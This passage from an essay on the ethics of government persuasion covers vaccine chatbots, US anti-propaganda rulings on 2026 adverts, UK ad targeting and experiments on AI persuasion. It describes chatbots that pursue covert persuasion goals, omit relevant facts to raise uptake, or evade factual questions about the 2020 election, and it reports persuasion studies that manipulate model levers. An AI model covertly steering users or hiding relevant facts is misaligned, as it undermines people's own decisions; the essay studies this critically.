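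Whether the omission matters depends on the user. Suppose the disease puts 40 in every 10,000 people aged 60 in hospital, and the vaccine prevents nine out of ten of those cases but puts 1 person in 10,000 in hospital itself. Vaccinating 10,000 people of that age cuts the number in hospital from 40 to 5, so a user who later learned about the side effect would have no reason to regret the decision. Now suppose the disease puts only 1 in 10,000 teenagers in hospital. Vaccinating 10,000 of them raises the number in hospital from 1 to 1.1, so a teenager thinking only of her own health would want to know about the side effect before deciding. She might still choose the vaccine to protect her grandparents, but a chatbot that didn't mention the side effect would have made that decision for her.

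Lawyers and election candidates also present one side, and few people object. Sunstein attributes this to their roles, since everybody knows that a candidate wants votes. He holds governments to stricter norms when they deal with citizens. A candidate also has an opponent who will supply the missing facts, while a chatbot's user has no one else in the conversation. A poster is one-sided too, but it has room for only ten words, and they are the same for everybody. A chatbot could explain both sides at any length, and it can search hundreds of true facts for the few most likely to move the person typing.

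This can happen without anyone at the ministry planning it. If developers reward a model for raising uptake, it may learn to mention the facts that raise uptake, whether or not they matter most to the user's decision. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as treating reasons as "causal levers", and this training would produce the same behavior even if nobody involved thought of reasons that way. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with no intentions can manipulate. Michael Klenk avoids this question by defining manipulation as influence exerted without caring whether it shows people real reasons. By that definition, developers who never checked which facts their system left out would be responsible for the result.

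This kind of manipulation is difficult to test for. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. They told one version of a model to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative tactics. Another version, much like the ministry's chatbot, had a covert goal but was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards. All the groups got one-sided information, so the studies can show what a chatbot adds to it but not what the one-sidedness does by itself.

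On Akbulut and colleagues' definition, manipulation always harms the process by which a person decides, whether or not it leads to a bad outcome. The teenager's decision-making is therefore harmed even if she stays healthy. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, however, applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a way to judge AI influence without listing manipulative tactics. They compare it with the effects of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks to people who disagree and questions rival experts. If a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as these polls, there is some reason to think its influence is legitimate. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six language models, and their opinions shifted in broadly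 the same direction as those of earlier deliberative poll participants. Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion need not come from similar reasoning. Their models also had no instructions to persuade, so the result isn't evidence about a chatbot that a ministry has tuned to raise uptake. But a ministry could use the same method. It could let one group discuss the vaccine with balanced material and doctors to question, let another use the chatbot, and compare the share of each group that decides to get vaccinated. If the share were much higher in the chatbot group, the ministry would have to explain what had persuaded the extra people. Any user could do an easier check by asking the chatbot for the best reasons against vaccination and seeing whether it gives them.

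## The view that purpose and legal authority decide

A few weeks before an election, a ministry might run an advert that credits its minister with the vaccination programme. Even if the advert named its sender and didn't distort anyone's reasoning about the vaccine, many people would object that public money was helping the minister keep her job. They would also doubt that the ministry had authority to spend money for that purpose. On this view, purpose and legal authority decide whether government persuasion is legitimate, and technique matters much less.

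On this view, a government with a lawful mandate may use AI to persuade hard for a public good, such as vaccination or resistance to foreign disinformation, but using the same tools to serve the people in office is abusive.

### Persuading hard for a public good

Public health ethics offers a way to judge when a government pushes people too hard. *Public Health Ethics*, a 2002 article by James Childress, Ruth Faden and colleagues, sets conditions for measures that override something people value, such as privacy or free choice. The measure must be likely to work, its benefits must outweigh what it overrides, and no gentler measure can reach the same goal. Officials should also intrude as little as they can and explain the measure to the people it affects.

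These conditions are stricter than they look, because officials have to apply them to what a technique adds. Suppose a region has 100,000 people aged about 60, and 60 per cent of them would get the vaccine without any campaign. A plain signed letter raises that to 64 per cent. A letter that uses a personal profile to choose between an appeal to fear and one to family duty raises it to 65 per cent. The profiled letter persuades 5,000 people, but the plain one would have persuaded 4,000, so only the extra 1,000 vaccinations count in favour of profiling. At the hospital rates imagined earlier for people of 60, those prevent three or four hospital stays. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether that justifies profiling 100,000 people. If the disease were ten times as dangerous, the extra vaccinations would prevent about 36 stays, and the case for profiling would be much stronger.

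The political theorist Corey Brettschneider defends state persuasion on different grounds in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012). A liberal democracy protects racists from punishment for their opinions, yet its laws rest on the idea that citizens are free and equal, which racists deny. If the state protects racist speech and says nothing more, the people under attack may reasonably conclude that it doesn't care. Brettschneider therefore thinks the state should also argue against the speech it protects, through officials' speeches, school lessons, monuments and public holidays. He calls this democratic persuasion.

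Brettschneider says the state may not ban or punish the opinion it opposes, and may promote only the values of free and equal citizenship, not a religion or a whole philosophy of life. His argument supports a campaign for equal rights and probably one against foreign forgeries, since citizens can't govern themselves as equals while another state fakes the evidence. It doesn't directly support vaccination drives or tax reminders, for which a government has to rely on its ordinary mandate. He would also let the state withdraw tax privileges from hateful groups, which is closer to pressure than to argument.

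Even a campaign against foreign forgeries can help one party. When a false accusation against James Talarico spread on the second day of early voting in Texas, a prompt federal correction would have served every voter and also helped his campaign. A government run by his opponents would have had a reason to keep quiet. Benefiting a politician therefore isn't enough to condemn a message. A better test is whether officials would have issued the same warning if the forgery had targeted their own side.

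### Self-praise and party messages in US spending law

The American ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" turns the restrictive half into rules that an auditor can apply. GAO reads the ban as covering covert propaganda and two kinds of message that an agency may have signed.

One is self-praise, which GAO calls self-aggrandisement. Since the early 1950s, GAO has objected to publicity meant to play up the importance of an agency or its work. Agencies may still explain what they do and defend their policies against critics. In practice, the test gives them considerable latitude, because any description of a successful programme makes the agency look good.

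The other is purely partisan material. Here GAO asks whether the material was designed to help a party or candidate and had no connection with the agency's official work, so a lot of material that helps a party is still allowed. In March 2004, during an election year, GAO examined a leaflet and adverts about a new Medicare drug benefit that President Bush had recently signed into law. It found notable omissions and other weaknesses but no violation, since the health department was entitled to tell people about the benefit.

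A year later GAO did find a violation, in a contract for monitoring the news. The Department of Education had paid a public relations firm to rate press coverage, partly on whether it conveyed that the Bush administration and the Republican Party were committed to education. GAO could see only a political use for that information. This was a small, early version of sentiment monitoring, and it shows that the purpose test can apply before a government sends any message. A ministry could use the same software to learn what worries parents about schools or which parents give the governing party credit for them.

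### The adverts praising President Trump

In 2026 two federal judges had to apply the ban to messages that were clearly not covert. In late September, about a month before the midterm elections of 3 November, the Trump administration began running television adverts that ended with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". The dispute, which also covered videos on official websites and social media, did not concern AI, but it is the fullest recent test of when openly signed government persuasion serves the wrong purpose.

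According to Bauer (2026), in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*, one of the adverts presented the president as a tireless warrior against communism, socialism and Marxism. Another celebrated the capture of Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. A third, "Final Battle", was almost identical to an advert from Trump's 2024 campaign. The Democratic National Committee (DNC) says that only the ending changed, where the government's caption replaced the campaign logo.

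The Department of Homeland Security provided $20 million for the campaign (PBS News, *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads*, 2026). Congress had set the money aside to commemorate border security, for instance with memorials and award ceremonies. The White House budget office approved raising this funding from $500,000 to $20.5 million on the day it received the request, according to Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026), which draws on a later ruling. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits counted 13,972 airings at an estimated cost of $12.6 million (Free Speech Center, *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security*, 2026).

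The White House defended the adverts as public service announcements like those of past administrations. It also called them a "reminder for Americans to love their country", according to Fortune's *Taxpayer-funded Trump ads violate laws against propaganda, experts say* (2026). Two Democratic members of Congress quote a spokesperson as saying the adverts were "clearly not political" because the president was not on the ballot, according to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026).

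Gore, Farley and Robertson (2026) report in *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* that some legal experts rejected the comparison with earlier administrations. The plaintiffs argued that a genuine public service announcement helps people to use a government programme, such as by signing up for a benefit, and that many of these adverts did not. The White House was right that earlier governments had also promoted their own policies, and the Medicare decision of 2004 shows how much the law tolerates. Its argument about the ballot is weaker, because an advert can help a president's party when he isn't standing and the self-praise test doesn't depend on an election.

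On 5 October, after both Republicans and Democrats had criticised the adverts, Trump said he would pay for them himself, with money raised for MAGA Inc., his main political fundraising committee. The government-funded adverts ran for about another week. By then the DNC had sued in Washington, and the watchdog group Common Cause had sued in New York along with a service workers' union, the union's political committee and a Democratic candidate for the Alabama legislature.

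| Date in 2026 | New York, Judge Jennifer Rochon | Washington, Judge Loren AliKhan |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Bars Homeland Security from spending on the adverts and orders it to cancel booked slots | |
| 28 October | | Blocks five adverts and freezes the $20 million |
| 30 October | Orders three adverts off official websites and social media | |
| 20 November | Refuses a longer ban | |
| 25 November | | Refuses a longer ban |

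Rochon based her first order on her view that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the spending exceeded what Congress had authorised and broke the restrictions on publicity and propaganda, according to Hutzler's *Trump's taxpayer-funded propaganda ads halted by federal judge* (2026). The department had said that weekend that it would stop buying the adverts, but she ruled that this didn't end the case. Lawyers at the Campaign Legal Center, which has an affiliate representing the plaintiffs, say the administration did not dispute at that stage that the adverts were illegal. Rochon's ban later ran to 15 November, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Using Taxpayer Funds for TV Ads* (2026). In Washington, AliKhan also found that the adverts likely broke Congress's propaganda ban, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*.

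The order of 30 October is the best evidence of where the line falls. The plaintiffs wanted at least 13 adverts taken down, and Rochon ordered three removed. "$5,000 to Americans" promoted the president's claim that every American would get that sum if Republicans kept control of Congress. Another was called "Cost of Socialism", and the third accused all Democrats of voting against ending the tax on tips. Rochon also cancelled any airings arranged through MAGA Inc.

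Newsday's *Judge orders 3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads to be pulled from TV* (2026) reports that the judge sided with the government on many of the others because the president's office may tell the public about its policies, justify them and answer attacks on them. A White House spokesperson called the order "lawless" and said it stopped the administration from "sharing patriotic videos". By this reasoning, a president may use an official website to argue for his tax cuts but not to tell voters what they will get for electing his party. This standard is closer to the partisan test than to the self-praise test, and it allows a lot of flattering material.

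After the election, both judges refused to extend their bans. Rochon held that the plaintiffs had not shown "imminent and irreparable harm" now that voting was over, according to WDBO's *Judge declines long-term ban on Trump's taxpayer-funded ads* (2026). In Washington, the DNC argued that new adverts could hurt it in Louisiana's December congressional runoffs, in elections the next year or in the 2028 presidential race. AliKhan answered that there is always an election somewhere, so the argument would let the party seek emergency orders "in perpetuity", as the Free Speech Center's *Judge won't issue long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026) reports.

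Neither court ruled that the adverts were lawful when it refused to block them. To win a ban before a trial, a party has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would do damage a court can't repair later. The DNC failed only on the damage. *Taxpayer Funded Ads* (Henderson, 2026) quotes a footnote in which AliKhan repeated her October finding that the DNC would probably succeed in its claim that the government had spent public money unlawfully. She also doubted the government's argument that White House staff time spent on the adverts could not break spending law. However, she wrote that the case "would be in a different posture" if an advert had attacked a specific candidate, or if there were evidence that the government meant to tip a particular election. In early December neither court had given a final ruling, and the parties in Washington had until 9 December to propose next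 steps.

The legal challenge exposed a probable abuse that a rule requiring the sender to be named would have missed, but only after the government had spent more than half of the money. Bauer, who was White House counsel under President Obama, predicted in September that any consequences would depend on Congress. The plaintiffs also benefited because the adverts ran on national television, where a tracking firm could count them and lawyers could list them by title. If a model had written a different message for each of a million voters, the plaintiffs might have had trouble showing a judge what the government had said.

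### A government chatbot that stopped answering

On 29 September 2026, while the adverts were airing, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information and services. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a White House design team built it and the General Services Administration runs it. The chatbot uses two commercial models, Grok and Gemini. The website tells users that every answer comes from official government websites, that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers, and that it doesn't offer "campaign or party information".

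On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. Asked about widespread fraud, it replied that official federal assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome, and that Joe Biden had won. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the chatbot's answers generally followed government records, even when the records contradicted the administration.

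The next day the chatbot answered the question about fraud differently: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still rejected the president's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever and cited official price data.

The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had caused the change. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information, which doesn't explain why the chatbot stopped giving an accurate answer. The rule against campaign or party information doesn't obviously explain it either, since the result of a past election is a matter of record. The promise about third parties is no reassurance here, because the government is not a third party.

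Officials are often right to stay silent. A tax office clerk who declines to discuss the last election is being impartial, and a government might sensibly want its chatbot to do the same. The inflation answer is also evidence against the idea that somebody ordered the system to protect the president on every topic.

But silence can mislead when people have good reason to expect an answer. Users of America.gov see the greeting "Whatever you need from government, start here", and the government holds official findings on the 2020 election. The wording of the refusal makes this worse because it describes a question of fact as a request for "political commentary". A user who has heard that the result is in dispute could take that description as confirmation.

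On this view, whether the silence was an abuse depends on the reason for it. If officials wanted the chatbot to avoid politics altogether, they were acting within their mandate. If they removed an answer because it embarrassed the president, they were using a public service to protect an officeholder. Outsiders could look for evidence of the motive by asking the chatbot the same questions about the 2016 and 2024 elections, which Trump won. If it refused to discuss any of the three elections, that would suggest a general rule, while refusing to discuss only 2020 would suggest that officials were protecting the president. Developers could also settle the matter by publishing the instructions they gave the system and the date of each change.

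### A good purpose without authority

A government can also have a respectable purpose but lack permission. In February 2022 the Secretary of Homeland Security signed a charter for a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate the department's work against false and misleading information. The department announced the Board in April, paused it in May and abolished it in August, before it had ever met.

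On 14 May 2026, four years after a senator had asked for a decision, GAO, which audits for Congress and is not a court, concluded that the department had no statutory authority to create the Board. Congress had barred the department from spending money on moving functions between its officers unless Congress explicitly allowed it (*Department of Homeland Security—Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition*, 2026). The department argued that the Board only helped officials coordinate duties they already had. GAO disagreed, because the charter gave the Board as a whole some of the policy office's duties and required the department's agencies to carry out the Board's decisions. GAO therefore found that the Secretary broke the law by signing the charter, but that the department was entitled to hire the Board's executive director.

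The decision did not address censorship or persuasion, and it left the department's agencies free to keep countering falsehoods themselves. Requiring legal authority is a useful check, because it held a department accountable for acting without permission even when its aim was defensible. But legal authority is a poor measure of manipulation, since Congress could have authorised the same Board with one sentence, and people who feared the Board would have feared it just as much.

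### Who decides what is good for the public

The most serious objection to this view is that governments define the public good themselves. The White House said its adverts taught people to love their country. Chinese officials can say opinion monitoring keeps society stable. The people who ran the US military campaign against the Sinovac vaccine presumably thought it served the national interest, and Filipinos had no say in that judgement. In an ordinary ministry, the officials who choose a campaign's aim usually also judge whether a technique is necessary and whether the campaign worked.

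Defenders can answer that legal authority exists to solve this problem. A legislature sets the purpose before the campaign begins, and auditors and judges who don't work for the ministry check the spending afterwards. The American courts could act in October because Congress had given the money for memorials and ceremonies. But this protection works only as well as those institutions do. In a one-party state, every campaign has legal authority. Even in a democracy, a majority could vote $20 million for adverts praising its own leader, which would remove most of the legal objection but not the moral one.

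People who hold this view therefore need a standard that doesn't come from the government of the day. Brettschneider offers one by limiting persuasion to the values of free and equal citizenship, but it is too narrow to cover most useful campaigns. A more general test is whether officials would run the same campaign in the same weeks if it helped their opponents. Nobody can observe this directly, but the timing, the size of a sudden budget increase or the reuse of an old campaign advert can be good evidence.

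The objection also has more force on some subjects than others. Nearly everyone wants fewer people in hospital, so a vaccination campaign serves an aim that most of its audience already shares. On immigration and drug policy, citizens disagree about the aim itself. Winning an election entitles a government to change the law on these subjects and explain the change, but it is less clear that winning entitles it to spend the taxes of people who voted against the policy on a sustained effort to change their minds.

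### The verdict on the vaccine campaign

The signed advert for everyone passes easily, since a health ministry exists partly to promote vaccination. The version aimed at areas of low uptake also passes, provided that low uptake really is the reason for choosing them. If the ministry picked marginal constituencies instead, the same advert would fail.

The profiled messages and the chatbot are easier to justify under this view than under the hidden-influence theory, because their purpose is lawful and worthwhile. They still have to meet the conditions from public health ethics. The ministry would need evidence that plainer messages could not achieve nearly as much, and it would have to tell the public that it uses profiles to choose which emotions to appeal to, or that it tunes its chatbot to raise uptake. Defenders who rely on the purpose alone would have to accept almost any technique that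 saves lives.

The minister's pre-election advert fails on this view, which is where it differs most clearly from the two views that look at the message itself. US spending law might still allow the advert, because an advert about a real vaccination programme is obviously connected to the ministry's work and GAO condemns only purely partisan material. An auditor would have a stronger case under the self-praise test if most of the thirty seconds were about the minister.

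The AI accounts that pose as neighbours are a hard case for this view. Their purpose is as good as the signed advert's. An American agency would have no authority to use them at home because Congress has banned covert propaganda, but a legislature that wanted more vaccinations could make an exception. The duty to explain the method to the people it affects would still count against the accounts, as Kant's publicity test did. Without that duty, someone who judges only by purpose and authority would have to approve of them as soon as the law allowed them.

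## The view that state profiling is itself the wrong

If purpose and authority decide what is legitimate, a more dangerous disease strengthens the case for profiling 100,000 people to learn whether fear or family duty will move each of them. A fourth view rejects that reasoning. Its supporters object to the standing power of a state that watches people, sorts them and speaks to each group differently. A health ministry that has worked out what frightens each citizen could use the same file next year to promote an immigration policy, and the next government would inherit the file. On this view, citizens have a complaint as soon as the file exists, even if every message so far has been honest and useful.

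Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where Collier and colleagues study what they call "influence government". They mean a state that uses the targeting tools of online advertising to change people's behaviour, with some of the targeting data coming from its own records.

### How researchers traced the campaigns

For their 2022 study, the researchers read 154 public sources, including government strategies and training materials, the websites of 30 marketing suppliers and accounts of 30 campaigns. These sources over-represent successes, as they acknowledge, because agencies rarely publicise failures and suppliers want more work.

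Their next source was harder to present in a flattering light. After scandals over political advertising, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened a library that shows approved researchers which audience an advertiser selected. Collier, Stewart and colleagues, in *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile*, used it to examine 15,325 adverts from 363 British public bodies. Horgan, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Policing*, studied more than 12,000 adverts from police forces, governments and crime-prevention charities. They also interviewed Police Scotland's communications staff and read internal plans and evaluations. The library has gaps, covers only one company's platforms and doesn't show who picked an audience or why.

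Many of the adverts went to a whole city or to all young men, but others had much narrower audiences. The National Crime Agency aimed the adverts in its cybercrime prevention programme at gamers aged 14 to 20. When one of them searched Google for a service that knocks websites offline, an advert warned that buying it was illegal and that the agency could act. This is one of the few campaigns with real evidence of an effect, because purchases of such attacks stopped growing in Britain while they rose sharply in comparable countries.

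The Home Office used the same tools on people who could not vote for it or complain to it. It ran a campaign to deter refugees in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel in small boats, using more than 600 combinations of message and audience in languages including Arabic, Pashto and Vietnamese. Some adverts showed sinking boats, search dogs and drones. The buyers aimed some adverts at people Facebook had classed as "away from family".

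The most quoted example is weaker. The Home Office supposedly used shopping data to find people who had just bought candles, and sent fire safety adverts to their smart speakers. The claim comes from a government training podcast, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Police and government use online 'influence' tactics to tackle crime*, so it is better evidence of what officials thought worth copying than of what actually happened.

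### From official records to advertising categories

Facebook has no advertising category for people whose homes are likely to burn, so a fire service can't target them directly. Officials start with their own records, such as fire call-outs, and work out which groups face or pose a risk. They or their contractors then add commercial profiles, which sort households by postcode, taste and spending. Finally, they look for advertising categories that roughly describe these groups.

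When the UK housing department wanted tenants to complain about bad social housing, it targeted an advert at parents under 45 who were out of work and interested in DIY. The researchers suspect that somebody took an interest in DIY as a sign that a home was in disrepair.

Facebook bars advertisers from selecting people by ethnicity, religion or sexuality. Public bodies reach such groups anyway by combining many permitted categories into what Collier and colleagues call a "patchwork profile". When Tower Hamlets council in London wanted Muslim residents to attend a meeting about hate crime, its advert went to people interested in subjects such as Islamic banking and Quran reading, and to people whose Facebook activity during Ramadan suggested they were observant. The targeting excluded anyone interested in drinking, gambling or American far-right commentators, so Muslims who gambled might never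 have heard about the meeting. *Influence Policing* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that limits on direct targeting appear to have pushed many police bodies towards more intrusive substitutes.

Another way to target adverts starts from a list of real people. An advertiser uploads scrambled contact details, Meta matches them to accounts, and its software finds a larger "lookalike" audience with similar habits. A benefits department could in principle do this with its claimants' details. In the 2023 figures, 20 of the Home Office's 642 advert segments and 6 of the Department for Work and Pensions' 281 used lookalike audiences. But advertisers can also build these audiences from people who follow their page or visit their website, so the figures don't prove that either department uploaded case records.

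The platform then uses an auction and its own predictions to choose who sees the advert, and the buyer can't tell how it chooses. One Home Office advert for Arabic speakers who had recently been in Brussels also reached people in Oman and Bangladesh, presumably former tourists or business travellers.

### What the public cannot argue about

Government messages used to be hard to hide. In 2013 the Home Office sent vans around London telling illegal immigrants to go home, and in 2019 it put warnings about knives on fried chicken boxes, which critics saw as stereotyping young Black Londoners. Both campaigns caused an outcry. The knife campaign also included targeted online adverts, which critics largely overlooked.

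The view's best argument is that profiling makes government messages harder to challenge in public. A journalist or a neighbour can object to a poster on behalf of the people it insults because everyone sees it, but when each group sees its own version, nobody knows what the government is saying to the others. One British charity that works against far-right extremism ran separate adverts for young people drawn to the far right, their parents and social workers. Advertisers can also exclude the people most likely to object. Horgan and colleagues found no formal way to hold police campaigns to account as police operations, because officials regard them as "just communications".

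Targeting can also make a police message more threatening. Someone who sees a police warning about child abuse images, and knows that online adverts are targeted using people's behaviour, may reasonably wonder whether officers have singled them out.

Meta has sometimes done the checking instead. It blocked or removed many state adverts, often because the buyers had not labelled them as political, and these included some from the Home Office's refugee campaign, where Meta enforced a disclosure that the department had neglected. Researchers would know little about any of this without Meta's ad library. The German research institute bidt argues that data-driven nudging usually depends on such cooperation between states and companies, and that it shifts power away from individuals. Citizens can still vote out the government, but they have no vote over the company.

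### Stigma and blowback

Profiles can also make a group look riskier than it is. Suppose the residents of each of two housing estates commit 100 offences a year in total. Police patrol the first estate more heavily and record 20 of its offences, but record only 10 on the second. A profile built from those records rates the first estate as twice as risky, so that estate gets the adverts, more attention and probably more recorded crime. Its residents, most of whom have committed no offence, learn that the state regards people like them as a problem.

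People who notice this may turn against the message or the sender, an effect researchers call blowback. The Home Office secretly funded SuperSisters, a culture website for Muslim teenagers, and the exposure of that funding caused a widely reported controversy. The 2023 report by Collier and colleagues lists less public ways campaigns can fail. Pictures of knives can lead more people to carry one, and an offender who keeps seeing police warnings may conclude that the police don't know about the offence. Commercial advertisers often don't want to reach the groups that police do, so the police win the ad auctions cheaply and show the same people the same warning too many times.

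It is unclear how often British campaigns have done such harm. The researchers studied adverts and the people who make them, and they call for more work on how targeted communities experience the adverts. Claims of stigma and blowback concern that experience, so for now they rest more on earlier research and a few scandals than on measurements of these campaigns.

### Hypernudges

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, explains why a nudge changes when software can adjust it continuously. A speed hump, which is an ordinary nudge, is the same for every driver and slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. Google Maps also leaves drivers free to ignore its suggested route, but when they do, it calculates a new one from their current location.

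Yeung describes three kinds of feedback in such a system. The software changes what a person sees in response to what they do. It sends data back to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else. It also adjusts the choices offered to everyone, based on patterns across the whole population. A single design can therefore steer millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time. She doubts that asking each person for consent makes this legitimate.

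She mainly criticized companies such as Facebook and Google, but a ministry could build the same loop. If a parent ignored a vaccine message about school outbreaks, the next message might mention a grandmother, and the ministry would learn which kinds of parents give in to appeals about which kinds of relatives.

British practice in 2023 was nowhere near this. Collier and colleagues saw only glimpses of automated control in a mix of old stereotypes, experiments and digital leaflets, with little or no evidence that the adverts achieved their aims. People still did much of the tailoring by hand. Generative AI removes part of that work, and Horgan and colleagues warn that it may amplify the harms they describe. Supporters of the view can add that a power can be objectionable even when it is not fully used. On its own, though, that argument would also count against the census, which is a standing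 power to sort people and which few of them would abolish.

### Freedom of thought

Human rights law might set a firmer limit. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, which states may not restrict even in an emergency. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, was the UN system's first comprehensive attempt to set out what the right includes. Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, examined four proposed elements: freedom not to disclose one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from their "impermissible alteration", and an environment in which people can think freely.

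Privacy is a qualified right, so a government may interfere with it for a good enough reason, and an epidemic might be one. But the right not to be forced to disclose one's thoughts is absolute, so if inferring a person's fears from their browsing counted as forced disclosure, a government could not justify it by the number of lives a vaccine campaign would save.

The law doesn't yet support that conclusion. Shaheed found that courts and UN bodies had largely avoided deciding what the right covers. Experts disagree even about what a thought is. The legal scholar Nita Farahany separates thoughts from emotions, inclinations and preferences, so on her account a guess that someone responds to fear would probably fall outside the right. Others treat emotion as part of thinking. Some want to count search histories as thoughts, but Shaheed warns that giving forms of expression absolute protection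 would cause difficulties, for instance in the justice system. He also notes that privacy law already covers such records. Every successful argument alters somebody's thoughts, and the word "impermissible" doesn't settle which alterations are wrong.

### The case for targeting

Defenders of targeting can argue that it reaches people whom general messages miss. Manchester's council advertised "heat banks", places to keep warm, to residents over 65 in particular districts. The adverts appeared 90,000 to 100,000 times to an audience of 5,000 to 10,000 people, or roughly 9 to 20 times per person. A government advert about violence against women, aimed at young men across England and Wales, appeared only 4,000 to 5,000 times, because large audiences attract more competing bids. Without targeting, a message with a small budget may reach hardly anyone.

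Speaking to groups differently is also often a courtesy. A reminder written in Polish is targeted. During the pandemic, when support workers could no longer meet victims of violence in hospital, the Scottish Violence Reduction Unit targeted phones in small areas around hospitals with ads offering help, voiced in local accents. Luton's council promoted the COVID-19 vaccine to Muslim residents through interviews with cricketers who had taken it, and Hackney's council had a local doctor answer a specific false claim about the vaccine. Anyone who objects to every difference between messages would have to object to all of these.

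Targeting can also spare people adverts they don't need. If a council wants 10,000 of its 500,000 residents to see an advert five times, showing it to the whole city takes 2.5 million viewings, 2.45 million of them by the other residents. A perfectly targeted campaign takes 50,000. But the platform has to sort all 500,000 residents to find the 10,000, which an untargeted campaign doesn't require.

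Collier and colleagues concede that there are dangers if the state does not use these tools. Fraudsters, sellers of illegal services and extremists already use them, and a government that stopped would leave these groups unopposed.

### Estimating need or estimating weakness

These replies defeat the claim that a state may never sort its public, but not a narrower one. Allowing targeting by location but not by inferred psychology would be a poor compromise, because a campaign can use postcodes to reach an ethnic group without selecting ethnicity. In March 2021, a one-day recruitment campaign for the intelligence services, which mostly pictured young Black Britons, targeted students and graduates of chosen universities and small areas with large Black communities. One of those areas included part of Moss Side in Manchester, where 47 per cent of residents in the census area were Black.

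A better line separates estimates of what people need from estimates of what will work on them. Age, language and local vaccination rates help a ministry decide who lacks something, while a guess that a woman gives way to fear helps it only to pressure her. This distinction isn't sufficient, because the department behind the housing advert was trying to help but guessed people's needs from what they read. People should also be able to anticipate how officials will use their data, and outsiders should be able to see who received which message. The 2023 report recommends a public register of campaigns and their targeting, which would address the complaint about private screens but leave the profiles in place.

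Even sympathetic critics find it hard to separate acceptable targeting from profiling. Horgan and colleagues praise "That Guy", a Police Scotland campaign urging men to challenge friends' behaviour towards women, for its open purpose, public involvement and broad targeting. But they also report that its adverts targeted men by relationship status and by interest in dating and pornography.

On this view, the signed messages chosen from a personal profile are the most clearly wrong of the six vaccine campaigns, and the wrong begins when the ministry infers who is fearful, before it sends anything. The advert for everyone is fine because it involves no sorting. The version for areas of low uptake is acceptable if the ministry chose those areas by their vaccination figures and lets everyone see the advert, but not if the areas are a disguised way of picking out a religion or an ethnic group.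 The chatbot needs no stored profile, so the verdict depends on whether the ministry keeps the conversations and links them to names, although thousands of private exchanges still leave the public with no common message to discuss. The view permits the minister's pre-election advert, since every voter can see it and complain. Oddly, it also permits the false neighbours if they post the same recommendation to everyone, because their deception requires no knowledge of the people deceived. It condemns them only if the ministry uses profiles to decide whom to befriend.

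## How much AI and personal tailoring add to persuasion

Most worries about AI persuasion depend on how well it works, though an objection to state profiling in itself does not. If a chatbot changes no more minds than a leaflet, a ministry that builds one is mainly wasting money. If personal data adds almost nothing, officials have little to justify the intrusion. Researchers have studied both questions with tens of thousands of people, though mostly in paid online surveys and not in government campaigns.

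### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a road toll. They ask 2,000 people to rate the toll from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the toll, while the other half talk to one about holidays. Afterwards everybody rates the toll again. If average support rises from 50 to 60 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the second, the chatbot's effect is the difference between the two rises, which is 8 points.

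Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except the conversation. The comparison group shows what changes would have happened anyway, for instance because people think harder about a question the second time. A follow-up weeks or months later shows how much of the change lasted.

A chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. The chatbot may look impressive compared with a chat about holidays but ordinary compared with a good leaflet. An 8-point effect on a scale may mean that everybody warmed to the toll a little, not that 8 in every 100 people changed sides. In studies that report the share of people who support a policy, an 8-point effect means that 8 more people in every 100 support it.

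### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to separate the factors that make conversational AI persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person to adopt a set position. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

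The average setup shifted people's views by 9.4 points. The same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Post-training that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
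| A newer GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |

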